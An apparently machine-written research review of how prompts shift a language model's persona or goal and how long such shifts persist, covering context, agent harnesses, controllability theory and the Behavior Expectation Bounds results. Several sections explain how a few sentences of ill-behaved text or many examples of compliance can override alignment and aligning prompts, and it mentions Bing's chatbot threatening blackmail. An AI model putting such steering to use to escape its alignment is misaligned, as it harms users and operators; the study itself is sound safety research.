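# Prompt-Induced Persona and Goal Shifts That Persist Beyond Single Outputs

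## How a model with fixed weights can keep a role or a goal

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a prompt is the text somebody gives it to continue. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A prompt can ask for one piece of text, or it can assign a role that also changes the answers to later questions. For example, if a user asks for a single sentence in a pirate's voice and then asks which tax form to file, the model answers the tax question in ordinary English. If the user first tells the model to be a pirate for the rest of the conversation, it answers the tax question and any later ones as a pirate.

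A model's persona is the character it speaks as, which shows in how it describes itself, its traits and its choices. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) points out that companies deliberately make their chatbots friendly and polite, partly through prompting and partly through training. Personas can also change without the company intending it. In February 2023, Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, and users reported conversations in which the chatbot threatened blackmail or professed its love.

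When a conversation shifts a model into a new role, such as a pirate, the model's weights don't change, so the role must be stored somewhere else.

### Everything the model reads is one text

Software first converts a prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. The model's context is all the text it reads before producing its next output. In the notation of Shanahan and colleagues, the model computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next (wₙ₊₁) given the context (w₁ … wₙ). Software draws one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred runs.

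The model receives a chat as a single sequence, with markers that show where each part begins. In an example from Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a manual for widely used open-source software, the sequence opens with an instruction to be a friendly chatbot that always responds in the style of a pirate. It continues with a user's question about how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, then the model's reply, which begins "Matey".

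The opening instruction in that example is a system prompt, which is text that a developer or operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Each message the user types is a user turn. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority when the two conflict. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives OpenAI's order of precedence, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant. OpenAI writes the "system" text and the builder of an application writes the "developer" text, and both serve as system prompts. The "assistant" text is the model's own earlier output.

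An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. It needs a harness, the software that assembles the model's context, runs its tools and restarts its sessions. Bolin describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model either writes a message to the user or requests a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the requested tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. This may repeat for hundreds of tool calls before the model writes to the user. By the end of a long episode (one complete run of an agent on a task), tool results and the model's own output can make up most of the context, with the original instruction far back at the start.

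### Nothing sticks in the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine which probabilities the model computes for a given context. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. Developers release updated versions, but between releases the weights stay the same, whatever users type. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that telling a model it did a good job doesn't change them. Even a chatbot that recalls a user's name from last month has only looked the name up and placed it in the context.

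Researchers are working on models that learn during use. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, presents a method that updates some of the weights while the model runs. But in October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as "largely static" and proposed a method to change that.

Anything that lasts in an ordinary chat model must be in text that the model reads again or in something that software supplies again. For example, each request that Codex sends to the model is stateless, meaning that the server does not rely on any record of the previous one, so the harness sends the entire history every time. In Bolin's example, the model reports that it has added a diagram, and the user answers that it's not bad but lacks the bike shed. If the harness did not send the model's report back to it, the user's complaint would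 refer to nothing. Similarly, a model told to be a pirate answers a tenth question by continuing a transcript that contains that instruction and nine replies in a pirate's voice.

The model still depends on the context it receives, even when a provider reuses earlier computation or a harness compacts a long history. Providers store some of the computation from earlier requests to avoid repeating it, but they can reuse it only where the new context begins with exactly the same tokens, so the stored work adds nothing that the text did not already determine. In compaction, Codex replaces a history that has grown too long for the context window (the most tokens a model can handle in one call) with a shorter list of items. One item is encrypted and holds what Bolin calls the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Users cannot read that item, so "text" is a slightly loose word for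 it, but the harness still has to send it.

How long a role lasts can therefore depend on where a programmer puts the instruction for it. OpenAI's guide for developers gives the same model the instruction "Talk like a pirate." in two different places, both times with the same question about JavaScript. In one example, the instruction goes into a separate field for top-level instructions, which applies to a single turn. In the other, it goes into the conversation as the first developer message and stays there as the conversation continues.

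### The default assistant as a character

This explains where the instruction is kept, but training helps explain why a model that is told once to "talk like a pirate" still does so when it later answers questions about taxes.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, mostly written by people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting such text well requires modeling the people in it. Their example is a story that a pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to complete. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like that, a model has to track what each character knows and wants.

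A pretrained model will act as a rough assistant if its context looks like a transcript of conversations with an assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 setup in which the prompt contained fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant. After these, the most likely continuation of a fifteenth conversation is another helpful reply.

Developers no longer rely on prompting alone. In post-training, the later stages of training, they adjust the weights so that the model gives the kind of replies they want in such dialogues. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods, including training on selected conversations, reinforcement learning from human ratings and training against a written specification. *Claude's Constitution* describes the character Anthropic wants its model to have. It uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects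 a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts. Post-training produces the default assistant, the helpful AI character that a chat model plays when nothing in the context calls for a different one. Anthropic compares pretraining to assembling an enormous cast of characters and post-training to placing one of them center stage.

Shanahan and colleagues had proposed the theatrical view three years earlier, mainly for models that had only been pretrained. On their account, a chatbot first role-plays the character its prompt describes, then the character shown in the conversation so far. The prompt's description is short, so later turns extend or overwrite it. They prefer to compare this to improvised theatre because the part isn't settled in advance. The model maintains a range of characters that fit the text so far, and each new line narrows that range.

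They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot picks nothing and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the person gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues add in a footnote that this is easy to fix by having the model write down the object, out of the player's sight, before the game starts. The fix matters here because it shows that text the model will read again can commit it to one of many possibilities.

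Marks and colleagues apply this idea to post-trained models in *The Persona Selection Model*. They describe post-training as producing a probability distribution over versions of the Assistant, heavily weighted toward helpful ones, which the context then shifts further. The paper explicitly does not assume that a single coherent persona stays the same across contexts. On this view, a pirate prompt makes a character the model could already play more likely than the default. Lu and colleagues studied three openly available models and concluded that post-training ties a model to its default persona "only loosely". Some ordinary conversations can gradually move a model away from that persona, which they call persona drift.

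This picture accounts well for behavior that nobody trained for, such as an assistant speaking of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. It accounts less well for a reply in which Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 = 8, affirmed it in the next line and apologized. Marks and colleagues read this as a model with limited skill performing a character badly. They may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if it can explain every unhuman behavior as a poor performance. They call it a useful mental model and are unsure how complete it is. To explain why a role spreads from one answer to the next, the theory only has to be right that the model continues the text in keeping with the speaker the text has established.

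### What "goal" means

Shanahan and colleagues ascribe no goals to the underlying model and allow only that a character can appear to have them. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model has goals. The views they describe range from one in which the model is an alien agent wearing the Assistant as a mask to one in which it resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no aims of its own. They also acknowledge that goal-directed behavior has no well-established definition.

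An agent's goal can be defined behaviorally, as what its choices consistently favor, which avoids the dispute over whether the agent desires anything. Suppose an operator's system prompt tells a purchasing agent to buy from the supplier with the lowest emissions. If the agent keeps doing so even when another supplier is cheaper, low emissions are its goal. If it drifts toward the cheapest supplier, low cost has become its goal, even if it still describes itself as a green buyer.

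Marks and colleagues measured a preference without asking the model what it prefers. They wrote the beginning of a user's message announcing that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to favor and one that it tends to avoid, and cut the message off just before the result. In one example, with the favored task on heads, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The lean toward the favored task persisted across fifty variants with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped. The pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically stayed near even odds, so the lean came from post-training. The result is hard to reconcile with a simple view of the model as playing the Assistant character, because the model was writing the user's line. However, the experiment covers only one narrow kind of choice, and a consistent lean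 in coin flips does not show that the model has a goal that could organize a day's work.

A model's persona and goal can also change independently. A model prompted to talk like a pirate may fill in a tax return exactly as the default assistant would, in which case the prompt changed its voice but not its goal. An agent can also take on a new goal and still sound like the same polite assistant, so how a model talks is weak evidence of what it will do.

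### What carries a role forward

A model with fixed weights can carry a role or goal into its next reply in three ways. The original prompt may still be in the context, where the model reads it again for each reply. The model's earlier replies may also be in the context, as examples of a speaker to match. Or the role or goal may be stored outside the conversation, in a file or in a prompt that the harness resends, so it can return even after the conversation is gone.

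A persistent role is hard to interpret because the instruction and the model's earlier answers ordinarily act together. If a model told to talk like a pirate is still doing so after thirty questions, its context contains both the instruction and thirty pirate-style answers, and either could be sustaining the role. Removing one would separate their effects, and OpenAI's top-level instructions provide a way to do this. If a developer chains one reply to the next without repeating the instruction, the instruction is absent from the context on the following turn, according to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* page. The first pirate-style answer is still there. If the second answer is also in pirate style, the instruction cannot be the reason.

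## Reaching one output compared with reaching a lasting pattern of behavior

Much of the mathematical work on prompting concerns a single output, such as one sentence written like a pirate. Its results are easy to mistake for results about a model that keeps writing like a pirate.

### Prompting as a control problem

Control theory studies how to steer a system, such as a car under cruise control, toward a desired state. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies it to language models. The system's state is the whole sequence of tokens so far, and either the prompter or the model supplies the next one. To simplify the analysis, the paper assumes that the model always picks its most probable token, so the same text leads to the same continuation.

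An output y is reachable from a starting text x₀ if some prompt u makes the model produce y right after reading u followed by x₀. For example, if the starting text is "The Titanic sank in the year", the output "1912" is reachable if some prompt placed before those words makes the model continue with "1912". The output "banana" is also reachable if a different prompt produces it. The prompter may not write the answer into the model's reply, because that would make every output reachable. The reachable output set contains all outputs reachable from a given starting text, and a model is output controllable if this set contains every possible token sequence for every starting text.

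Nobody can check every starting text against every output, so Bhargava and colleagues defined a version of controllability for a dataset of pairs (x₀, y), where x₀ is the starting text and y is the target output. A model is k-ε controllable on the dataset if prompts of at most k tokens can reach the target output for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the pairs. For example, if prompts of at most ten tokens reach 97 targets out of 100, then k is 10 and ε is 0.03. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of control theory for these models, uses the same definitions.

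The experiments used Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, open models that were current in 2023 but have since been superseded. For each of 5,000 short passages from Wikitext, a dataset of Wikipedia articles, a search program looked for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make the model output the token that came next in the article. It succeeded at least 97% of the time on all three models. The researchers then took 25 passages and searched for prompts that would produce each of the 75 next tokens to which the model gave the highest probability, succeeding at least 85% of the time.

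The 97% figure is the least surprising of these results, because the true next word in an encyclopedia article is usually one that a model already finds plausible. A third experiment is more informative. The researchers drew targets evenly from the model's entire ranking, from the likeliest token to the least likely, and on Falcon-7b the search reached only 46.43% of them. But among the targets it did reach, the original rank made little difference to how long the prompt had to be, and some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. A low probability under ordinary conditions is therefore poor assurance that a model won't produce something. The true figures may also be higher, since a search can miss a prompt that exists. (A separate theorem in the paper bounds what prompts of a given length can do to one component of the model.)

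Each of these tests ended after a single token. The search also started over for each pair of passage and target word, so a prompt that made Falcon-7b finish one passage with a bizarre word would not necessarily work on another. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledged these limits and left longer outputs and chatbot conversations to later work.

### Meaningful sentences and existence proofs

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) begin *Taming AI Bots* closer to the subject of personas, with reports that users had talked a popular chatbot into a "state of mind" in which it wrote spooky or outrageous things. They define that state as the text currently in the model's context window and ask which states a user can bring about.

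Most possible token sequences are gibberish, so Soatto and colleagues consider only meaningful sentences, which they define as any that someone could assemble from pieces of text found on the internet, whether or not they are true. They use a classifier to group sentences by meaning, so "The ship sank" and "the vessel went down" could count as the same target. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input leads the model to produce it almost surely within a finite number of steps. Without "almost surely," the requirement would be too easy to meet, because a model that samples its tokens at random can produce nearly any sentence with some tiny probability.

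They conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable in this sense, but the conclusion depends on assumptions about such models. One assumption, which they postulate and don't measure, is that the function from context to output is surjective, meaning that every output has at least one input that leads to it. Bhargava and colleagues instead objected that leaving out meaningless text also leaves out the odd inputs that a practical theory of prompting has to cover.

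Two years later, *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proved a version of the missing condition. It showed that a transformer of the GPT type, the design behind most chat models, is surjective for almost every setting of its weights. As a demonstration, Jiang and Haghtalab made GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, which could not have been in its training data. However, the theorem allows arbitrary lists of numbers as inputs in place of token representations. People who type prompts can only choose among actual tokens, so, as Jiang and Haghtalab note, the theorem does not directly apply to them. It also does not establish how hard it is to find a suitable input.

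Even a complete theorem about typed prompts would leave the pirate question open. Getting a sentence, or any other with the same meaning, into the context happens at one moment, and doing so does not establish how the model will answer the next forty questions.

### Steering a conversation turn by turn

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) extends reachability to dialogue. It scores each reply on a measurable property, such as formality on a scale from 0 to 1. A score is reachable at turn t if some sequence of user messages leads to a reply with that score at that turn. A model is controllable over a range of scores if every score in that range is reachable from every opening. In practice, the paper accepts scores reachable from at least 90% of openings.

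In the main experiment, the researchers asked three small models for a story with a given level of formality. If a story missed the target, the next user message said whether it was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. With only the request and this feedback, none of the models covered the full range of formality within five turns. When the opening request also included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. The models often overshot the target despite the feedback. Control improved with size among Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters, so these results don't set a limit for today's leading models. They do show that prompting can fail to produce something as simple as a moderately formal story.

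Cheng and colleagues measured steering, though, with the user correcting the model on every turn, so their results aren't evidence of how the model would behave once the corrections stopped. Their definition also counts only the score at turn t. A conversation that swings from very formal to very casual and lands on 0.3 at turn five therefore counts as reaching 0.3, as does one that stayed there from the start.

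### One prompt for many inputs

String reachability means that for every pair of starting text and output, some prompt connects them, but the prompt can be different for each pair. It doesn't guarantee that a lasting role is possible, because that requires a single prompt that produces the right kind of reply to most later inputs.

A single prompt can determine a model's behavior on every input, at least in an artificial model. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu et al., 2024) constructs one transformer for which every computable function has a prompt that makes the transformer compute that function correctly on all inputs. The prompt is effectively a program, and the transformer is an interpreter that runs it. The weights were designed by hand, and training might not produce anything similar. But the result shows that the transformer architecture itself doesn't prevent a model from following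 one instruction across unlimited inputs.

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks to predict coin flips, with a randomly biased coin behind each sequence. They then searched for a prefix that would make a network best predict a coin that landed on one side 20% of the time. A prefix of six freely adjustable lists of numbers achieved the best possible predictions, but the best prefix of six actual flips did not. They had optimized the prefixes for sequences of 50 flips, and the successful one lost only a little accuracy on sequences of 200.

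No prefix succeeded when the target was an even mixture of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with an 80% chance. Any evidence in the prefix pulls the network toward a single bias. A prefix with equal numbers of heads and tails, for instance, suggests a fair coin, which is a poor guess when the coin is always strongly biased one way or the other. Changing the weights solved the problem. The theory behind the experiment explains why a prompt can select one learned behavior but may be unable to produce an exact blend of several. Whether this carries over to characters in a large chat model is uncertain, but it fits the idea that a role prompt picks out a character the model could already play.

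### Defining a sustained policy

A definition of lasting behavior has to name the prompt u, the number of turns T over which the behavior should last, and the distribution D of inputs that will arrive in those turns. It also needs a score s(t) between 0 and 1 for how well the reply at turn t shows the behavior. For the pirate, a simple score is 1 for a reply in pirate's English and 0 for any other reply. The prompt u produces a sustained policy if

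E[(s(1) + s(2) + … + s(T)) / T] ≥ c

E is the average over inputs drawn from D and over the model's random choices, and c is a threshold the tester sets in advance. In words, the replies over the whole stretch have to be pirate enough on average.

A claim that a persona "lasted" means little until these terms are specified. Ten questions about ships are a different D from ten questions about tax, and the same prompt may pass on the first and fail on the second. The average can also hide how the failures are distributed, which an operator would probably want to know. A score of 0.9 may mean that the model drops the pirate persona one time in ten in every conversation, or that it keeps the persona throughout nine conversations in ten and never adopts it in the tenth.

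Even if prompts can get a model to produce any single output, they may not be able to get it to sustain a pattern of behavior. Suppose a model repeats any sentence a user asks it to repeat and otherwise answers as the default assistant. A user can get it to produce any line a pirate might speak, and so express any meaning such a line could have, one request at a time. But if the user then asks about tax forms, the model answers in ordinary English. No prompt makes it talk like a pirate for even two turns of normal conversation.

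The implication also fails in the other direction, since a model can sustain a pattern of behavior without being able to reach every output. Suppose a developer blocks a model from ever producing the word "zebra". The model can't reach any output that contains the word, so it is not output controllable. It could still hold the role of a pirate for a thousand turns, because the role leaves the exact wording open and doesn't require that word.

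### A two-state illustration

An example with made-up probabilities shows how much measures of persistence can differ. Suppose a model is always either in a role or out of it, and a prompt has just put it in the role. On each turn, a model in the role has a 0.05 chance of leaving it, and a model out of the role has a 0.01 chance of returning.

The chance that the model stays in role for 20 turns without a break is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance that it is in role at turn t, whether or not it left in between, is 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.94ᵗ, or about 0.41 at turn 20. As t grows, this chance approaches 1/6, which is the chance of returning divided by the sum of the chances of leaving and returning (0.01/0.06).

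| Measure in the invented example | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of being in role at turn 1 | 0.95 |
| Chance of an unbroken run through turn 20 | 0.36 |
| Chance of being in role at turn 20 | 0.41 |
| Average share of turns 1 to 20 in role | 0.63 |
| Average share of turns 1 to 100 in role | 0.30 |
| Long-run share of turns in role | 0.17 |

A tester who looked only at the first reply would report a 95% success rate. If a sustained policy requires an average of at least 60% of turns in role, the prompt produces one over 20 turns but not over 100, although the model hasn't changed. The long-run share of turns in role isn't enough to describe the behavior either. If the per-turn chances of losing and regaining the role were 0.5 and 0.1 instead of 0.05 and 0.01, that share would still be one sixth, but the probability of an unbroken run of 20 turns would be about one in a million. The first model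 keeps its role for long stretches and then loses it for longer ones, while the second keeps it only briefly each time.

In the example, the starting role eventually stops mattering. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves something similar about language models in general. A Markov chain is a process whose next step depends only on its present state. A language model is a Markov chain if it keeps generating text and drops the oldest token whenever its window is full. Such a model settles into the same long-run mix of texts whatever the initial prompt was, though this may take a very long time. The paper's toy model, with two possible tokens and a window of three, needed about 300 steps at an ordinary level of randomness, and at a low level it had not settled after a million. A chat product also differs from the theorem's setting because users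 keep adding text, and its software may keep the system prompt in the window throughout the conversation.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had models play customers with a set goal in simulated shopping and airline conversations. At each turn, they compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for sticking to the goal. The gap hovered around a level that differed from model to model, rather than continuing to grow. They estimated that level by fitting a straight line, change = a + b × gap, and finding where the change is zero. The two-state example follows an equation of the same form, since the probability of being in role changes by 0.01 − 0.06 × (its current value) on each turn and stops changing at one sixth.

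When Dongre and colleagues restated the goal at turns 4 and 7, the estimated level for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 20.4 to 17.6. In the invented example, a reminder that raised the chance of returning to the pirate persona from 0.01 to 0.05 would raise the persona's long-run share of turns from one sixth to one half. The measured result deserves some caution because the conversations were short and part of the gap exists simply because Llama and GPT-4.1 are different models. A gap that fluctuated around a fixed average from the first turn would also give the fitted line a downward slope, so the slope is weak evidence that anything pulls a drifting model back. Stability is also not necessarily reassuring, since the invented example without reminders is stable with the persona missing from five turns out of six.

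Fixed chances per turn are a simplification, because a model reads its own earlier replies. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that in long, repetitive tasks, models perform worse when their context contains their own past errors, and keep going for longer when the software shows them only the most recent turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), summarizing earlier work on Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, reports that larger models also show this effect, but that it disappears when a model reasons before answering. If roles behave like errors in this respect, which is a guess, each turn in role makes the next more likely, and a model that has dropped its role becomes steadily less likely to resume it. The first few turns would then matter much more than the two-state example suggests.

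### Four tests

The definition lets the tester choose the later inputs and scores, and almost any prompt will pass if those choices are easy enough. A demanding evaluation checks that the behavior continues after the text that induced it stops, extends to unrelated inputs, persists despite contrary input, and appears in actions as well as in self-description.

To find out whether a role lasts, the tester has to stop reinforcing it. The formality experiments by Cheng and colleagues don't test this because the corrections never stop. A mild version of the test ends the reminders but leaves the original prompt in the context. The strict version also removes the prompt, which happens automatically if the software drops the oldest text from a full context window. Soatto and colleagues write that the initial prompt then "slides out" of the state. A prompt that fails the strict version may still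 work well for a company whose software resends it on every turn. Such a prompt satisfies the definition while it is present, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the conversation can sustain the behavior without it.

Testing a model on unrelated inputs distinguishes a role from a reaction to a topic. A model that talks like a pirate when the questions are about treasure may only be matching the subject, so the tester should also ask it to fix a spreadsheet formula. The input distribution D should cover the same range of inputs as the claim being tested. Cheng and colleagues note that their statistical guarantees hold only for the distribution of inputs that the tester sampled, and any claim about a persona is limited in the same way. Twenty conversations about the sea, for example, don't show how the model behaves on other topics.

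Contrary instructions can test how strongly a behavior persists. In a second experiment, Dongre and colleagues told models to write exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, within 100 to 200 words, then spent eight turns asking for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. The gap from the reference fluctuated but did not grow steadily. At turn eight, the instructions became impossible to reconcile and every model's behavior shifted. This test doesn't show whether a behavior should persist, since giving way is sometimes correct. If a user set up the pirate persona and now asks for plain English, a model that keeps talking like a pirate is a bad assistant. If the operator's system prompt requires the pirate and a user objects, keeping the persona may be what the developer trained the model to do.

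Self-descriptions are the easiest evidence to collect, but there is good reason to distrust them. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve chat models prompts that described an agreeable character. On a standard personality questionnaire, the models rated themselves as much more agreeable than they did under default prompts. To test whether the models gave in to other people's opinions, the researchers had each one answer a moral dilemma, showed it the same dilemma again with a conflicting opinion from a user, and recorded whether it switched its answer. The persona had little or no consistent effect on switching across three wordings of the prompt. Similarly, a prompt for a self-controlled character raised self-reported self-control but did not reliably change how many cards the models turned over in a gambling game.

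One can fairly object to the choice of tasks, because the expected links between traits and behavior come from studies of people. A model could reasonably play an agreeable character who is kind to everyone and still keeps her own view of a moral dilemma. Han and colleagues also left out reasoning models. But the gambling result is harder to dismiss, since restraint is close to what self-control means. Anyone who had only asked these models to describe themselves would have concluded that the personas had changed their behavior.

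## Why a few sentences can change all later replies

A model told to "talk like a pirate" may answer later questions about taxes or spreadsheets in pirate's English, even though the instruction mentions neither topic. One explanation is that a model's context works as evidence about who is speaking. That evidence bears on everything the speaker says next, so a few words can affect hundreds of later replies.

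Human readers also infer from a few lines how a character will behave. Someone who opens a novel in the middle and finds a captain cursing the ship's cook will expect him to curse characters who appear later. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), a paper on AI shopping agents, credits Jacob Andreas with applying this idea to language models. Andreas argued in 2022 that a prompt narrows down which writer the model should continue as.

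### Working out where a text comes from

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) formalizes a related idea mathematically. In its setup, every training document has a hidden "concept", such as being a short biography, which determines how its text runs. To predict the rest of a document well, a model has to identify the concept from the opening. In the paper's example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". On the paper's account, the examples suggest biographical text, in which a nationality tends to follow a name.

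In symbols, the model adds up the predictions of all the concepts, each weighted by its probability:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The last factor is the posterior, the probability of each concept after the model reads the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to how common the concept was in training multiplied by how probable the concept makes the prompt. Xie and colleagues proved that the posterior concentrates on the right concept as the prompt includes more examples, if the concepts produce sufficiently different text. Each example must provide enough evidence to outweigh the prompt's oddity, since ordinary documents don't string unrelated examples together. The proof and experiments concern artificial text generated by simple statistical processes.

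*PICLe* (2024) replaces concepts with personas. It treats the model's output as a weighted blend of what many personas would write, and a prompt changes the weights. Marks and colleagues similarly regard a prompt with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests as overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with every request. For the same reason, they expect a model that has begun a reply by agreeing to continue it as a compliant Assistant would.

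This account holds exactly only for idealized models. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study transformers trained on sequences from a known set of random processes. With unlimited data and capacity and perfect training, such a transformer's predictions would be exactly the weighted average in the formula. They add that earlier work found the account a good approximation in other synthetic settings, such as fitting lines to example points. For a chat model trained on a large share of human writing, no one has a list of the possible speakers or their starting probabilities, so researchers have to test the account less directly.

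### A model as a mixture of two characters

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used this reasoning to estimate how long a prompt has to be to change a model's behavior. Their framework, called Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 to +1 on some behavior, such as politeness. It then splits the model's distribution over text, P, into two components:

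P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ generates ill-behaved text, P₊ generates well-behaved text, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Wolf and colleagues studied harmful behavior, but the algebra is the same if P₋ is a pirate persona and P₊ is the default assistant.

The split alone assumes very little, because one can always divide a distribution in two, for example by sorting the training text by source. The results depend on how different the components are, which Wolf and colleagues describe with three more quantities:

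- β is a minimum for the evidence in a sentence that P₋ writes. The evidence is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the sentence is under P₋ than under P₊, and on average it has to exceed β, however much of P₋'s text came before.
- β′ is a maximum for the average evidence in the other direction, from sentences that P₊ writes.
- σ limits how much sentences vary in how telling they are. Over n sentences, the variance of the total evidence stays below nσ².

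A prompt s then changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

log odds of P₋ after s = log(α / (1 − α)) + log(P₋(s) / P₊(s))

Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about 20, β′ about 30 and σ² about 50 for agreeable and disagreeable behavior in Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from 2023. For the behaviors they studied, log(1/α) was between 18 and 30. The midpoint, 24, gives the ill-behaved component a weight of about one in 26 billion, so its behavior would almost never appear unprompted.

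Two sentences that each supply evidence of 20 are enough to reverse those odds. The first raises the log odds from −24 to −4, a probability of about 2%, and the second raises them to +16, which makes P₋ practically certain. Evidence of 20 means that a sentence is 485 million times more likely under one component than under the other. A single sentence can reach this ratio because the ratios for each token multiply. Wolf and colleagues measured it on continuations of eight tokens, where a factor of about 12 per token is enough.

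### How many sentences it takes

Theorem 1 guarantees that some prompt of

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

sentences brings the average score of the model's next sentence to within ε of the ill-behaved component's. With ε = 0.1, this is (24 + 2.3 + 1.4) / 20, or about 1.4, so two sentences suffice. The guarantee isn't limited to one freakish prompt. According to an extension of the theorem, with the same values, at least 90% of the passages that P₋ might write would have this effect once they are longer than five sentences.

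Training that makes bad behavior rarer adds little protection. If the ill-behaved component were a thousand times rarer, the required prompt length would grow by log(1000)/20, about a third of a sentence. Another theorem shows that having the model write n replies and showing only the best behaved adds log(n)/β, which is less than a quarter of a sentence for a hundred replies. The guarantee fails only if α is zero or the components stop being distinguishable.

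Theorem 2 adds a preset aligning prompt, a passage of good behavior that an operator places before the conversation. If it contains |s₀| sentences, the sufficient length becomes

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β + (β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1

The second term cancels the evidence that the aligning prompt supplied for P₊. The third allows for an aligning prompt that gives unusually strong evidence, though the guarantee can still fail with probability δ. The final 1 counts an ill-behaved sentence that has to come first, because the theorem assumes that the components stay distinguishable only after such a sentence has appeared. (The printed theorem has δ in place of ε in the first term, but the proof uses ε.) With four aligning sentences and δ = 0.1, the terms are 1.4, 6, 2.2 and 1, which total about 10.6, so eleven sentences suffice.

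In a conversation, the model's own replies also count. If a user simply asks for something offensive, an aligned model will probably refuse, and the refusal then stays in the context as a sample of P₊'s writing. Theorem 3 says that with n replies of lengths |a₁| to |aₙ|, the user's messages need a total of

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β + Σ [(β′/β)|aᵢ| + (σ/β)√(n|aᵢ|/δ)] + n

sentences. With three replies of two sentences each, the total is 21.6.

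| Setting | Length that suffices, in sentences |
|---|---|
| One prompt, nothing before it | 1.4, so 2 |
| One prompt after a four-sentence aligning prompt | 10.6, so 11 |
| Conversation with three well-behaved replies of two sentences | 21.6, so 22 in total |

The theorem gives only sufficient lengths, so shorter prompts may also work. Wolf and colleagues' own test suggests that it allows far too many extra sentences for overcoming an aligning prompt. They gave Llama 2 13B chat passages of disagreeable text, one sentence at a time, and judged its replies by hand. After one sentence, all the replies were well behaved, but after a few more the model often answered in the disagreeable character. Adding an aligning prompt delayed the change by only about one sentence, whereas the theorem allows more than nine extra sentences for an aligning prompt of four.

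Part of the gap exists because the theorem has to cover bad cases. The aligning prompt may also be weaker evidence than the theorem assumes. Theorem 2 treats it as text generated by P₊, with each sentence supplying evidence of up to 30 on average. Real aligning prompts are usually instructions from a developer, and an instruction to be polite can precede a rude reply as well as a polite one. A polite reply is more direct evidence of the model's role. If this is right, a few of the model's own replies in character might protect a role better than a longer instruction, though the test didn't compare them.

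The test also makes β = 20 look too high for the model whose behavior changed. Wolf and colleagues measured the distance between the chat model's predictions and those of the disagreeable character, then fitted a line to the decline in this distance over the first three sentences. The line gave log(1/α)/β as 3. If log(1/α) is 24, β is about 8, and theorem 1 requires four sentences, which is closer to what they observed than the two required when β = 20.

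The two estimates came from differently formatted text. Wolf and colleagues measured β = 20 using disagreeable passages that the chat model could read without changing its behavior, so they could treat the model as the well-behaved component. The passages that did change its behavior contained the same kind of statements in another layout. A mixture can account for this after the fact, since layout affects a text's probability, but no one could have predicted from α, β and σ which layout would change the model's behavior.

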